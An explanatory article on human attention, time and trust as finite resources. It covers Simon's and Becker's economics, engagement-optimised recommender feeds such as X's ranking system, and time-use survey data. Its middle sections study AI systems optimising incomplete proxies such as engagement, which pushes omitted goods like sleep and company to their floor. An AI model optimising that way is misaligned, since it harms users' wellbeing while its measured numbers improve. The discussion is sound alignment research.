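# Human Attention, Time and Trust as Finite Resources Contested by AI Systems

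## What makes attention, time and trust finite?

Human attention and time are resources in the economist's sense because people have a limited amount of each, and what they spend on one thing they cannot spend on another. Attention here means the mental capacity that a person directs at one thing at the expense of others. The attention economy is the set of markets in which firms compete for people's time and attention, usually to sell it to advertisers. Firms now do much of this competing through AI. Recommender systems choose and rank what each user sees on social media and video apps, and chatbots have become another place where people spend hours. Trust is the willingness to rely on a person or a source without checking everything, so it affects how much attention people must spend on checking.

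The usual starting point is a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, which soon multiplied, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention," as Simon wrote in a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Economics of Information Overload* (2015).

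Learning from a report requires both the report and time to read it. When reports were rare, their scarcity limited what people could learn. Broadcasting and the photocopier made reports plentiful but did not give people more time to read them. Once a person's reading time is full, another report adds to what they know only if it replaces a less useful one. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) collects excerpts in which Herbert Simon describes a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind during busy periods in world events. The office bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether its officials, up to the Foreign Minister, could read any faster. Simon concluded from such cases that a filtering system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

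Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, thought Simon's account of attention was too simple. He described attention as a series of operations: noticing a target, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. If that is right, reading time understates how much attention a message takes, since a message read in two seconds may occupy someone for the next ten minutes.

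### The fixed day

Time has the simplest limit of the three, and the economist Gary Becker gave it a formal treatment. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, started from the remark that a ticket price is not the whole cost of a play, because the playgoer also gives up an evening. He modelled households as small factories that combine goods and time to produce the things people actually want. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's hours. Sleeping takes a bed, a house and hours. In the simplest case, where each hour of work earns the same wage, a household faces a single constraint:

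Σ pᵢxᵢ + Σ wTᵢ = V + wT

Here pᵢ and xᵢ are the prices and quantities of the goods that go into activity i, Tᵢ is the time it takes, w is the hourly wage, V is income from other sources and T is the total time available. The left side adds up what the household spends on goods and the wages it gives up by not working. The right side is the income it would have if it worked every hour.

For someone who earns $20 an hour, a two-hour film with a $12 ticket costs $52, including $40 of time. Two hours on a free video app cost $40, all of it time. Simon had urged friends to work out the cost of their *New York Times* subscription the same way, counting the hours they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel. Becker thought it unrealistic to treat leisure as using only time, since virtually all activities use goods as well. Advertising-funded apps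 come close to using only time.

People can trade time for money by working more, and they can buy goods that save time, but they cannot lengthen the day. Becker's *Nobel Lecture* (1993) calls limited time the most fundamental constraint. Economic and medical progress have lengthened lives, but the flow of time "always restricts everyone to 24 hours per day". Time therefore grows more valuable as goods become abundant, and Becker concludes that a utopia in which everyone's needs are fully met is impossible. The shortage of hours would matter more in an economy with plentiful energy and materials than in a poor one.

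The time budget is the rule that a person's main activities add up to 24 hours a day. It counts only main activities because people can do two things at once, such as cooking and listening to a podcast. Becker dealt with this overlap in a footnote by assuming that the shared time could be divided cleanly among the activities, which is convenient but not obviously true. How much a person can fit into an hour depends on attention.

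### The variable limit on attention

*The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023), a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2025, defines attention as the selective allocation of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource" to some tasks to the exclusion of others. Economists call a thing rivalrous when one use of it rules out another. A million people can read the same news story, but one reader cannot give the same moment of thought to two stories. People also cannot save up most of their attention, so an hour of inattention on Monday does not leave an extra hour of concentration for Tuesday.

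Loewenstein and Wojtowicz conclude in their survey that attention reflects a cascade of constraints, among them where the eyes point, how much working memory holds and how far a person can override habit. In a 1957 experiment they describe, Fairbanks, Guttman and Miron played two passages of prose at once, one into each ear, and listeners could follow only one. But listeners had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. In 1972 Allport, Antonis and Reynolds found that people could follow a spoken message while sight-reading music. So the limit depends on which streams compete as well as on how much information arrives. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz still accept treating attention as a single resource, as a simplification, for planning, weighing risks and revising beliefs, which draw on working memory and self-control together.

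The idea that attention is a single shared pool comes mainly from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Earlier theorists had looked for a bottleneck, a stage in the brain that handles one item at a time. In *Attention and Effort* (1973), Kahneman proposed that people have a general capacity for mental work, which they can divide fairly freely among activities until the total demand exceeds it. For example, a driver who chats on an open road normally stops talking while turning into traffic. Kahneman still allowed for bottlenecks, because two tasks interfere more when they use the same mental processes.

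The amount of attention a person has available changes. Kahneman compares a schoolboy who reads a detective story during the lesson with one who has grown drowsy at the sound of the teacher's voice. The first is attending to the wrong thing, while the second has less attention to give to anything. Capacity rises with arousal, at least from low levels, and arousal rises with the demands of the task, much as a power station burns more fuel when someone switches on a toaster. Intention has surprisingly little effect on how much effort people make. Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska gave people an easy and a harder task, with either ten cents or two cents at stake on each trial, and measured the width of their pupils as a sign of effort. The larger stake made a marginal difference on the easy task and none on the harder one, while the difficulty of the task mattered far more. Kahneman called the study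 far from conclusive, but he tentatively concluded that people can choose to start or stop an activity, and that once they are in it they mostly supply the effort it requires. If so, the effort people make depends a good deal on which item they see next, and in a feed the recommender system chooses that item.

Fatigue, practice and interest all affect how long people can pay attention. The published version of Loewenstein and Wojtowicz's survey, quoted by Conversable Economist, discusses "cognitive endurance", the ability to keep attending to something difficult. Researchers have linked its limits to performance that declines over time in medicine and school examinations, and some evidence suggests that practice improves it. Chess grandmasters can play dozens of games at once because long experience has made much of the work automatic. Curiosity and absorption make it pleasant to stay with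 an activity and boredom makes it unpleasant, but these feelings do not necessarily follow a person's considered priorities. For example, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe people who become so absorbed in social media that they scroll for longer than they would like.

In *Is Attention Really Effort?*, Bruya and Tang (2018) complain that psychologists have rarely questioned Kahneman's equation of attention with effort. Attention can be scarce even if that equation is wrong, because someone absorbed in a feed may feel no strain and still be unavailable for anything else.

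Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. They calculate how many bits are needed to distinguish the outcomes that matter to a task, then divide by the time it takes. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor takes in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, so nearly all of that information never reaches thought or behaviour.

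The estimate of 10 bits per second looks solid as an order of magnitude, but it is a poor guide to any particular activity. Kahneman wrote in 1973 that estimates of human channel capacity were too inconsistent across tasks to be useful, and Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They regard that spread as small beside the hundred-million-fold gap between the information rates of the senses and behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, adds that the rate covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, and that the existing estimates all come from people using natural bodies and fixed interfaces. The rate also doesn't measure how much a person enjoys or is moved by what they attend to.

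Even a rough ceiling on how fast people can take in information means that a company seeking more of someone's attention cannot get far by sending information faster. It has to win more of that person's time, or a larger share of their attention while they do something else, as a phone does at dinner.

### Trust as a stock

Unlike attention and time, which are lost if unused, trust lasts. It builds up over years of kept promises, and a single discovered lie can destroy much of it. In economic terms, trust is a stock, like savings, while attention is a flow.

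Trust also substitutes for attention. Simon recalled his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." A practised salesman talks faster than the customer can think, so the customer finds the flaw in the argument only the next day. The rule gives the customer time to find it before signing. A customer who trusts the seller goes without this protection, which is safe only if the trust is warranted. It is an open question whether trust is also finite in the stricter sense that relying on one source leaves less trust for others.

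### How a feed turns attention into revenue

An advertising-funded platform gives its service away and sells advertisers the chance to appear in front of its users. The more time users spend on it, the more advertisements it can show. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies therefore tune their feeds to maximise measures such as session length, engagement and return visits per day, because these indicate how much attention they can sell. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. The essay concludes that feeds serve advertisers first and users second.

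The code that the social network X released in January 2026 gives an unusually clear view of how its "For You" feed ranks posts. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, the system first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the whole network. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and ranks the posts by their totals.

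Suppose, for illustration, that a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34. Post B ranks higher even though the user is less than half as likely to like it, and its score would be the same if most of the replies were angry. In May 2026, an update to X's code added advertisements, from which the platform earns its money, as another source of material for the feed.

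When a user pauses on a post, replies to it or quickly scrolls past, that response goes into the user's history, which the model uses for its next predictions. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, a trade-press report, notes that the new system processes such signals immediately, whereas posts under the old one could gain traction hours after publication. These signals change the model's input, while retraining changes the model itself. In retraining, engineers adjust the network's parameters so that it better predicts how people responded to the posts they saw. The updated model then ranks new posts, and people's responses to those posts become the next training data. Since users can respond only to what the feed shows them, this data partly reflects the system's earlier rankings.

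Published code does not fully show what a feed favours. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, points out that earlier versions of X's code openly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts. In the current version, a trained model selects the posts, so readers of the code can no longer find such a preference written as a rule.

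Engagement in this loop is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. For example, the platform records that someone watched until one in the morning but not how much sleep they lost.

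## Why would pursuing one goal take time from others?

A recommender system that gets better at keeping people on an app can reduce their sleep, even if it has no data about sleep, because the extra minutes must come from somewhere in a 24-hour day. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by the philosopher Sven Neth in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), makes the general point. When a system optimises a function that depends on only some of the variables, it will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically and works out when it leads to harm.

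### Optimising a partial list

In the model, a human represents any designer and a robot represents any AI system. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility U is a single number that measures how good a state is, and it rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound.

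The human cares about L attributes of the world but cannot write them all down, and so gives the robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L. The robot then changes the world step by step, within what is feasible, until the proxy is as high as possible.

By Theorem 1, if the process settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor. Suppose the robot settled while one of these attributes was still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could spend on an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so that state could not have been final.

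This need not be a bad outcome, since the neglected attributes might matter very little. Theorem 2 gives a stricter condition for serious harm. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, any change that goes far enough in one direction becomes impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following: for any u, however low, any proxy that omits something and any attribute it omits, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at u or below if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

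Diminishing returns usually satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. The condition holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, if the extra cost never approaches zero, and if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually tends to zero.

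In the reviews on the NeurIPS conference's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee thought the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and that the theorems were fairly simple intuitions when put into prose. That seems right. The theorems are still useful because they separate the two things the harm depends on: how attributes trade off against each other, and how far the neglected ones can fall.

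### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed. Utility is the sum U = A + B + C + D, where A is advertising revenue, which depends on watch time or clicks, B is engagement quality, C is content diversity and D is community well-being. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents the user's finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only A and B into the proxy. The feed begins with a chronological or random ranking, which scores well on diversity and well-being.

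For example, suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below zero, and the system raises A and B equally.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The optimisation helps at first. The resources each attribute uses grow with its square, so giving up a little of C at the starting point allows a gain in A about seven times as large. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and no feasible state is better. After that, each further gain in A lowers overall utility. The trade is worst in the last stretch, where the proxy rises by only 0.14 while C and D each lose their last unit and utility drops by nearly 2.

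A company that tracked only A + B would see its numbers improve throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ran their version with every possible pair of attributes in the proxy, and each time utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### The day as a budget

Time suits this model better than most resources do, because the constraint is exact. Take a person whose day has four parts and whose utility is

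U = 8 ln(sleep) + 10 ln(work and chores) + 3 ln(company) + 3 ln(feed)

with each part in hours and the hours adding up to 24. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so the ninth hour of sleep adds less than the fifth. The weights are invented, and the formula is not to be trusted near zero, where it makes a day without a feed infinitely bad. For ordinary days it behaves sensibly. The best plan gives each activity the same share of the day as its share of the weights. Since the weights add up to 24, that means 8 hours of sleep, 10 of work and chores, 3 of company and 3 of the feed.

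Now the recommender system gets better at holding attention, and the feed gains one hour from sleep and one from company. The change in utility is

8 ln(7/8) + 3 ln(2/3) + 3 ln(5/3) ≈ −1.07 − 1.22 + 1.53 ≈ −0.75

Utility has no natural unit, but 0.75 is what this person would lose if the day were 44 minutes shorter and they divided the rest as well as possible. Moving six minutes from sleep and six from company to scrolling lowers U by only about 0.009, far less than a proportional share of that loss, because near the best plan the last few minutes of every activity are worth about the same. On this formula, twelve more minutes of scrolling does almost no harm to someone whose day was already well arranged.

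Suppose instead that the feed truly becomes better for the user, and its weight rises from 3 to 6. The best plan is now about 7.1 hours of sleep, 8.9 of work and chores, 2.7 of company and 5.3 of the feed. The user loses nearly an hour of sleep to the feed but is better off overall, because under the new weights this plan beats the old one by about 0.98, which is worth 51 minutes of the day.

The same schedule can also leave the person worse off. If the feed's true weight is still 3, but the person has drifted into 7.1 hours of sleep and 5.3 of the feed because the app is hard to put down, utility is about 0.75 lower than under the original plan. A survey that recorded only hours would show no difference between these two people. Displacement alone therefore doesn't prove harm, and other evidence is needed to find out whether the person values the extra hours as much as their behaviour implies.

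*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models households that split their online time at home between leisure, such as streaming, and chores, such as paying bills. An activity is a "time luxury" if people spend more hours on it when its quality improves, and a "time necessity" if they spend fewer. Paying bills online is plausibly a necessity, because a better site lets the user finish sooner and do something else. Improving one activity therefore does not always take time from others, and an AI tool that completes a chore well may free time for them.

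*A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) gives better leisure technology a much larger role. In its decomposition, this technology is the biggest single factor in the decline of fertility, because it makes leisure more attractive relative to having children. The paper also cites 2021 research in which better computer games can explain a 2% fall in the labour supply of young American men. These results depend on the models behind them. Models of this kind usually assume that people choose the use of time that is best for them, which would mean that people who work less because of better games prefer the extra leisure to the work they give up.

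Even if designers included sleep and company in the objective, they would still have to get the weights right. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that cover every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some proxies that rise with both, the best choice is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

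Any state in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse scores highest on some proxy of this kind. In the time budget, every schedule that fills the day is such a state. With weights of 3, 6, 1 and 14, for example, the highest-scoring schedule has three hours of sleep and fourteen of the feed. Cross and colleagues prove only that such bad proxies exist and leave open how likely training is to produce one.

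### Why abundance does not lengthen the day

If growing wealth makes every hour twice as good, with better beds, food and films, then utility rises by 24 ln 2, or about 16.6, under any schedule, because ln(2h) = ln 2 + ln h. The best plan is still 8, 10, 3 and 3 hours, and moving two of those hours to the feed still lowers utility by 0.75. The richer person is much better off but loses as much utility from badly spent time as before.

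The Swedish economist Staffan Burenstam Linder's 1970 book *The Harried Leisure Class* is about time. Linder thought goods were crowding out culture because they take time to use and look after, though people had hoped that an end to material worries would make room for it. He calls the idea of "total affluence" a logical fallacy in passages reproduced in a review of the book from the series A Book in Five Minutes.

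Linder argued that as wages rise, an hour off means giving up more income, so people try to get more out of it. They use more goods per hour, do several things at once, and replace things they would once have repaired. They also spend less time thinking before they buy, which he considered sensible, since it is "extremely rational to consider less and less per decision" when time is valuable. If he was right, growing wealth by itself leaves less time for deliberation.

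Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023), which borrows Linder's title, applies his theory to the United States. Real output per person has doubled since the early 1980s but the length of the day has not changed, so people choose fast food and films on demand over plays and live music. The post quotes the economist William Baumol's summary that rising productivity reduces demand for things "whose consumption is expensive in time".

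Linder's theory has trouble explaining long hours on social media, because a free feed takes only time. In the earlier example, at a wage of $20 an hour, the film cost $52 and the free video $40, counting the viewer's time. If the wage doubles, they cost $92 and $80. The film goes from 30% more expensive than the video to only 15% more, so higher pay should move people away from free video. Feeds do offer items that last a few seconds and fit into gaps or alongside other activities. The theory explains this fragmentation better than it explains people spending more hours in total.

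Marginal Revolution also argues that none of this lowers well-being, because people who could afford a slower life have chosen a faster one, and their hurry is a by-product of being richer. This is the same argument as the one about the improved feed, and it has the same weakness, since it assumes that people choose well.

Abundance could give people more time if machines did the work and chores. In the example, automating half of those ten hours would free five a day. People might not take those hours as leisure, though. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes expected his grandchildren's generation to work 15 hours a week, yet few people outside retirement work so little. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tyler Cowen (2026) said that AI had made him much busier, because the rewards for working hard are now unusually high and people who hold back risk falling behind. He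 expects total leisure to rise eventually, but at 64 he doubts that he will see it unless AI also lengthens his life. One economist's experience is weak evidence, especially since he likes testing new models, but the mechanism is the one Linder described.

Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), argues that AI will shift scarcity rather than end it. As machines make standard goods cheap, people will spend more of their income in what Imas calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what the customer buys. This sector includes teaching, care, therapy, hospitality and art. Starbucks spent years replacing staff with automation, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints, making a print exclusive raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-generated work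 by 21%.

Imas's case rests partly on an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, account for over 75% of past shifts of economic activity between farming, manufacturing and services. Imas thinks demand for relational goods could keep growing for a very long time, though "time constraints and other scarce complements still matter".

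Those constraints may matter more than the essay suggests. An hour of therapy takes an hour from both the therapist and the client, so an economy that spends more on human contact needs more time from both providers and clients. Feeds and chatbots would compete for the same hours.

In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objected that people have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages and still spend close to nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors keep producing new machine-made things to buy. The two disagree about how much of future income will go to workers, but this matters little for the time budget, because watching machine-made entertainment takes hours just as attending a concert does.

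### Where real users differ from the model

Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and hours cannot fall below zero. Neth gives the example of a world with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither good can be negative. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), with utility 4.25. This is much worse than a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but slightly better than a starting point of (2, 2), where it is 4. Neth adds that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, which is a strange requirement.

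Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today. If it holds, fully optimising the proxy must end with people worse off than they are now. Sleep clearly meets the condition, because a life with no sleep at all would be worse than an ordinary one, however it was arranged. Company probably meets it for most people. Actual Balance gives a firmer reason to worry about time than Theorem 2 does, but it too describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes.

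A bigger difference is that the robot in the model moves the resources itself, whereas a feed only ranks posts and the user decides when to stop. In the four-attribute example, if the user leaves as soon as utility drops below its starting value of 16, the system can go no further than (7, 7, 1, 1). At that point the user is no worse off than at the start but has lost all of the improvement available at (5, 5, 5, 5), and the proxy has still reached 99% of its maximum. So the freedom to leave limits the damage, but a company that maximises engagement can still profit from taking users close to the point of leaving.

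Even this protection depends on users noticing what they have lost. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025), which argues for taxing the capture of attention, notes that people can in principle choose what to focus on but find it very hard to ignore someone shouting next to them. Notifications and similar design tricks work in much the same way. In the time budget, users are harmed only if the weights they act on differ from the weights they would later endorse. This is the case for people who scroll for longer than they would like, though how common they are is an empirical question.

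Slack also weakens the argument. If the four-attribute feed starts at (1, 1, 5, 5), the squares add up to only 52, so the system can raise A and B to 5 without touching C or D, and utility climbs from 12 to 20. People have similar slack when they wait for a bus or can listen to something while ironing, and the user loses very little when a feed takes those minutes. Once the feed has filled those gaps, it can grow only by taking time from something the user values more. Time diaries can show which activities have shrunk.

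One NeurIPS referee rejected the whole set-up because it seemed to need an AI that could perform arbitrary actions, when real systems had narrow tasks. But a narrow system is enough to take time from other goals. A feed doesn't need any control over when someone goes to bed, because the person holding the phone shifts time from sleep to the feed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first forbids the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. The second lets the human revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, each step then makes the human better off. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state, provided that each new proxy covers both the most and the least sensitive attributes.

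Another referee noted that this requires knowing the utility function that the designers could not write down. Holding things constant can also be perverse in a changing world. For example, a robot required to hold a growing tree at its present height would have to keep cutting it.

Users are better placed than designers here, because they have at least some idea of how tired they are. A lock that closes an app at eleven each night is a crude version of the first remedy. It protects sleep from that app but does nothing to protect work, chores or time with other people.

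## What has growing screen time displaced?

When screen time grows within a fixed day, the hours come from older media, time with other people, paid work, housework, or sleep, which has its own research literature. What people lose depends on which of these they give up. *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (Ramey, 2007) lists the enjoyment scores, from 0 to 10, that Americans gave their activities in a 1985 survey. Visiting people scored 8.2, television 7.8, paid work 7 and housework 5.8. If an evening on a feed is about as enjoyable as an evening of television, someone who gives up television for it loses little, someone who gives up housework gains, and someone who gives up visits loses. Enjoyment is a crude measure, since people also work for the money and see friends for reasons other than fun, but the comparison shows that total screen hours mean little without knowing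 what they replaced.

### How a time diary works

A time diary records everything a person did in one day, in order, and how long each activity lasted. For the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003, an interviewer telephones one randomly chosen person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and goes through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. For each activity except sleep and other personal care, the person also reports where they were and who was with them. Someone who was doing two things at once has to name the main one. If they can't, the interviewer records whichever they mentioned first.

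Coders then sort the activities into categories. Each minute counts only once, so the average day totals exactly 24 hours. Answers to questions such as "how many hours a week do you watch television?" have no such check, because they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

The averages include people who did none of an activity that day. For example, socialising averaged 35 minutes because about 30% of people socialised, for nearly two hours on average, and the rest did not socialise at all.

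### The American day in 2015 and 2025

The table compares the 2015 and 2025 diaries from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2016, 2026), in minutes per day.

| Main activity | 2015 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 167 | 157 | −10 |
| Games and leisure computer use | 25 | 37 | +12 |
| Socialising | 41 | 35 | −6 |
| Other leisure and sports | 80 | 81 | +1 |
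| Paid work, including commuting | 212 | 199 | −13 |
| Household activities, such as cooking and cleaning | 110 | 119 | +9 |
| Personal care, mostly sleep | 578 | 588 | +10 |
| Everything else | 226 | 223 | −3 |

Total leisure was about 5.2 hours a day in both years. Television still took half of it, 2.6 hours, in 2025. The row for games and computers includes social media and video games, but also board games and other recreational computer use, so it only roughly measures time spent on feeds.

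The twelve extra minutes of games and computers did not necessarily come from the sixteen that television and socialising lost. Paid work also lost thirteen minutes, and household activities gained nine. Gains and losses must balance in the table, but the totals don't show which activity replaced which.

The shares of people who did each activity on a given day are more informative. The share who socialised fell from 38% to 30%, but those who did socialise spent longer at it, 115 minutes compared with 107. The share who watched television fell from 80% to 74%, while viewers still watched for about three and a half hours. People did these activities on fewer days, rather than spending less time on them each day. This is not what one would expect if feeds took a few minutes from each activity, though the average visit may have lengthened partly because short visits disappeared.

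Socialising here means face-to-face contact and social events. It excludes meals with friends, which count as eating, and phone calls, texts and video calls, which have their own category. That category grew by only two minutes, so remote contact as a main activity offset little of the loss. Interviewers also ask who was present during most activities, and those answers would measure time spent with others more fully than the socialising figure does.

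### Did the heaviest new users lose the most?

If games and feeds had displaced time with other people, the age groups that took them up most should have lost the most socialising. The 2015 release reports leisure by age separately for weekdays and weekends. Weighting the two 70 to 30, which reproduces the published totals, gives these changes from 2015 to 2025, in minutes per day.

| Age | Games and leisure computer use | Television | Socialising |
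|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | +27 | −55 | −7 |
| 20–24 | +22 | −3 | −13 |
| 25–34 | +33 | −15 | −7 |
| 35–44 | +12 | −20 | −3 |
| 45–54 | +8 | −19 | −11 |
| 55–64 | −3 | −10 | +2 |
| 65–74 | −1 | +10 | −4 |
| 75 and over | +2 | −3 | −7 |

People over 75 added two minutes of games and computer use and lost seven minutes of socialising. People aged 25 to 34 lost the same amount of socialising but added 33 minutes of games and computer use. Socialising fell most among people in their early twenties, who added a lot of games and computer use, and next most among people aged 45 to 54, who added little. The results by sex fit displacement better. Men gained about 17 minutes of games and computer use and lost seven of socialising, while women gained seven and lost four. Each age group contains only several hundred diaries, so differences of a few minutes are not meaningful. Still, something other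 than games and computers must have reduced older people's socialising, and it may have reduced younger people's too.

The case that new media replace old media is strongest for teenagers, whose television time dropped by nearly an hour, twice what games and computers gained. Some of the rest went to sport, homework and time they described as relaxing or thinking, which rose from about 7 minutes a day to 25. Some of that relaxing may well have included phone use.

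Americans did more housework, especially cooking, so there is no evidence here that screens displaced it. Average time in paid work fell, but an ageing population would lower it even without other changes, because people over 65 do little paid work. In the diaries, men aged 25 to 34 worked 40 minutes a day less in 2025 than in 2015, while men aged 20 to 24 worked 37 minutes more.

### How far to trust the comparison

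The share of people who socialised fell by nearly eight percentage points between 2015 and 2025, too much for chance to explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics interviewed about 10,900 people for 2015 and about 6,100 for 2025. In simple random samples of those sizes, chance would rarely shift the difference between the two shares by more than a point and a half. The survey's more complicated design adds some error, but not enough to change this conclusion.

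The 2025 survey is also missing 43 days of diaries, because interviewers made no calls during the federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November. The Bureau gave extra weight to the diaries from mid-November to the end of December so that they would represent the whole quarter, and it says it cannot measure the effect on its estimates. For the gap to explain the entire six-minute fall in socialising, people would have had to socialise roughly 50 minutes a day more in the missing weeks than the replacement diaries show. That would be more than double the usual amount, and the replacement weeks already include Thanksgiving and Christmas.

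Bias from who answers the phone is harder to bound. Interviewers call a household on the same weekday for up to eight weeks, and people who are often out with friends may be harder to reach. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but if it grew between the two years, part of the measured fall in socialising may not be real.

### The phone at the dinner table

The diary records someone who scrolls through dinner only as eating. The American survey collects almost no information on secondary activities, the things people do alongside their main one. It does record secondary care of children under 13, which gives some idea of how much the method can miss. In 2025, adults living with a child under six spent 2.3 hours a day on childcare as their main activity and another 5.3 hours with a child in their care while they did something else, most often leisure or housework. Those 5.3 hours need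 not involve close attention, because being responsible for a child who is awake is enough to count. Phone use may similarly include many light or interrupted minutes that a record of main activities leaves out.

People can do several things in the same hour, which is a serious objection to treating the day as a fixed budget. Main activities in time-use surveys add up to 24 hours because interviewers make people choose one at a time. In 1975 the economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter criticised the household-production model on similar grounds. If people fit their extra scrolling into bus rides, advertisement breaks and meals, screen time could double without reducing the time recorded for any other activity.

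Screen use would then reduce the attention people give to other activities. Americans spent about 73 minutes a day eating and drinking in 2025, slightly more than in 2015, but the diaries don't show whether they talked less during that time. Someone who reads messages during a conversation probably follows one of them less well, because both require language, like the two passages in the listening experiment described earlier. Multitasking therefore weakens the claim that feeds must take hours from other activities, but does much less to weaken the claim that they take attention from those activities.

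### Free time has grown before

The amount of leisure in a day can change. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, linked five American time-use surveys from 1965 to 2003 and concluded that leisure had grown by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women, depending on the definition. Their 2006 working paper put the gain on their preferred measure at 7.9 hours for men and 6.0 for women, after adjusting for changes in the population. Men gained leisure by doing less paid work. Women's paid work rose by about 5 hours a week, but their unpaid work at home fell by about 11.

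Aguiar and Hurst's explanation starts from Becker's idea that households combine goods and time. A family can spend less time cooking by buying a microwave or a takeaway, but it can do little to shorten the time it takes to watch a film. They suggest that leisure could even be defined as the activities in which bought goods cannot easily replace a person's own time.

They illustrate it with a household that wants two things. One, such as meals, takes both goods and time. The other, such as television, takes only time. The household's utility is

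U = δ ln c₁ + (1 − δ) ln c₂

where c₁ is the amount of the first thing, c₂ the amount of the second and δ the weight on the first. With total time set to 1 and w as the wage, the best plan is

leisure = 1 − δ, home production = δ / (1 + w^(σ−1)), paid work = the rest

where σ measures how easily goods replace time in making meals. Take δ = 0.6 and σ = 2. When the wage doubles from 1 to 2, home production drops from 0.3 of the household's time to 0.2 and paid work rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Leisure stays at 0.4. In this model the microwave sends people to the office, which describes part of what happened to American women. But their leisure rose as well, and so did men's. Aguiar and Hurst present the rise as evidence against the common assumption in economics that leisure stays constant as wages grow.

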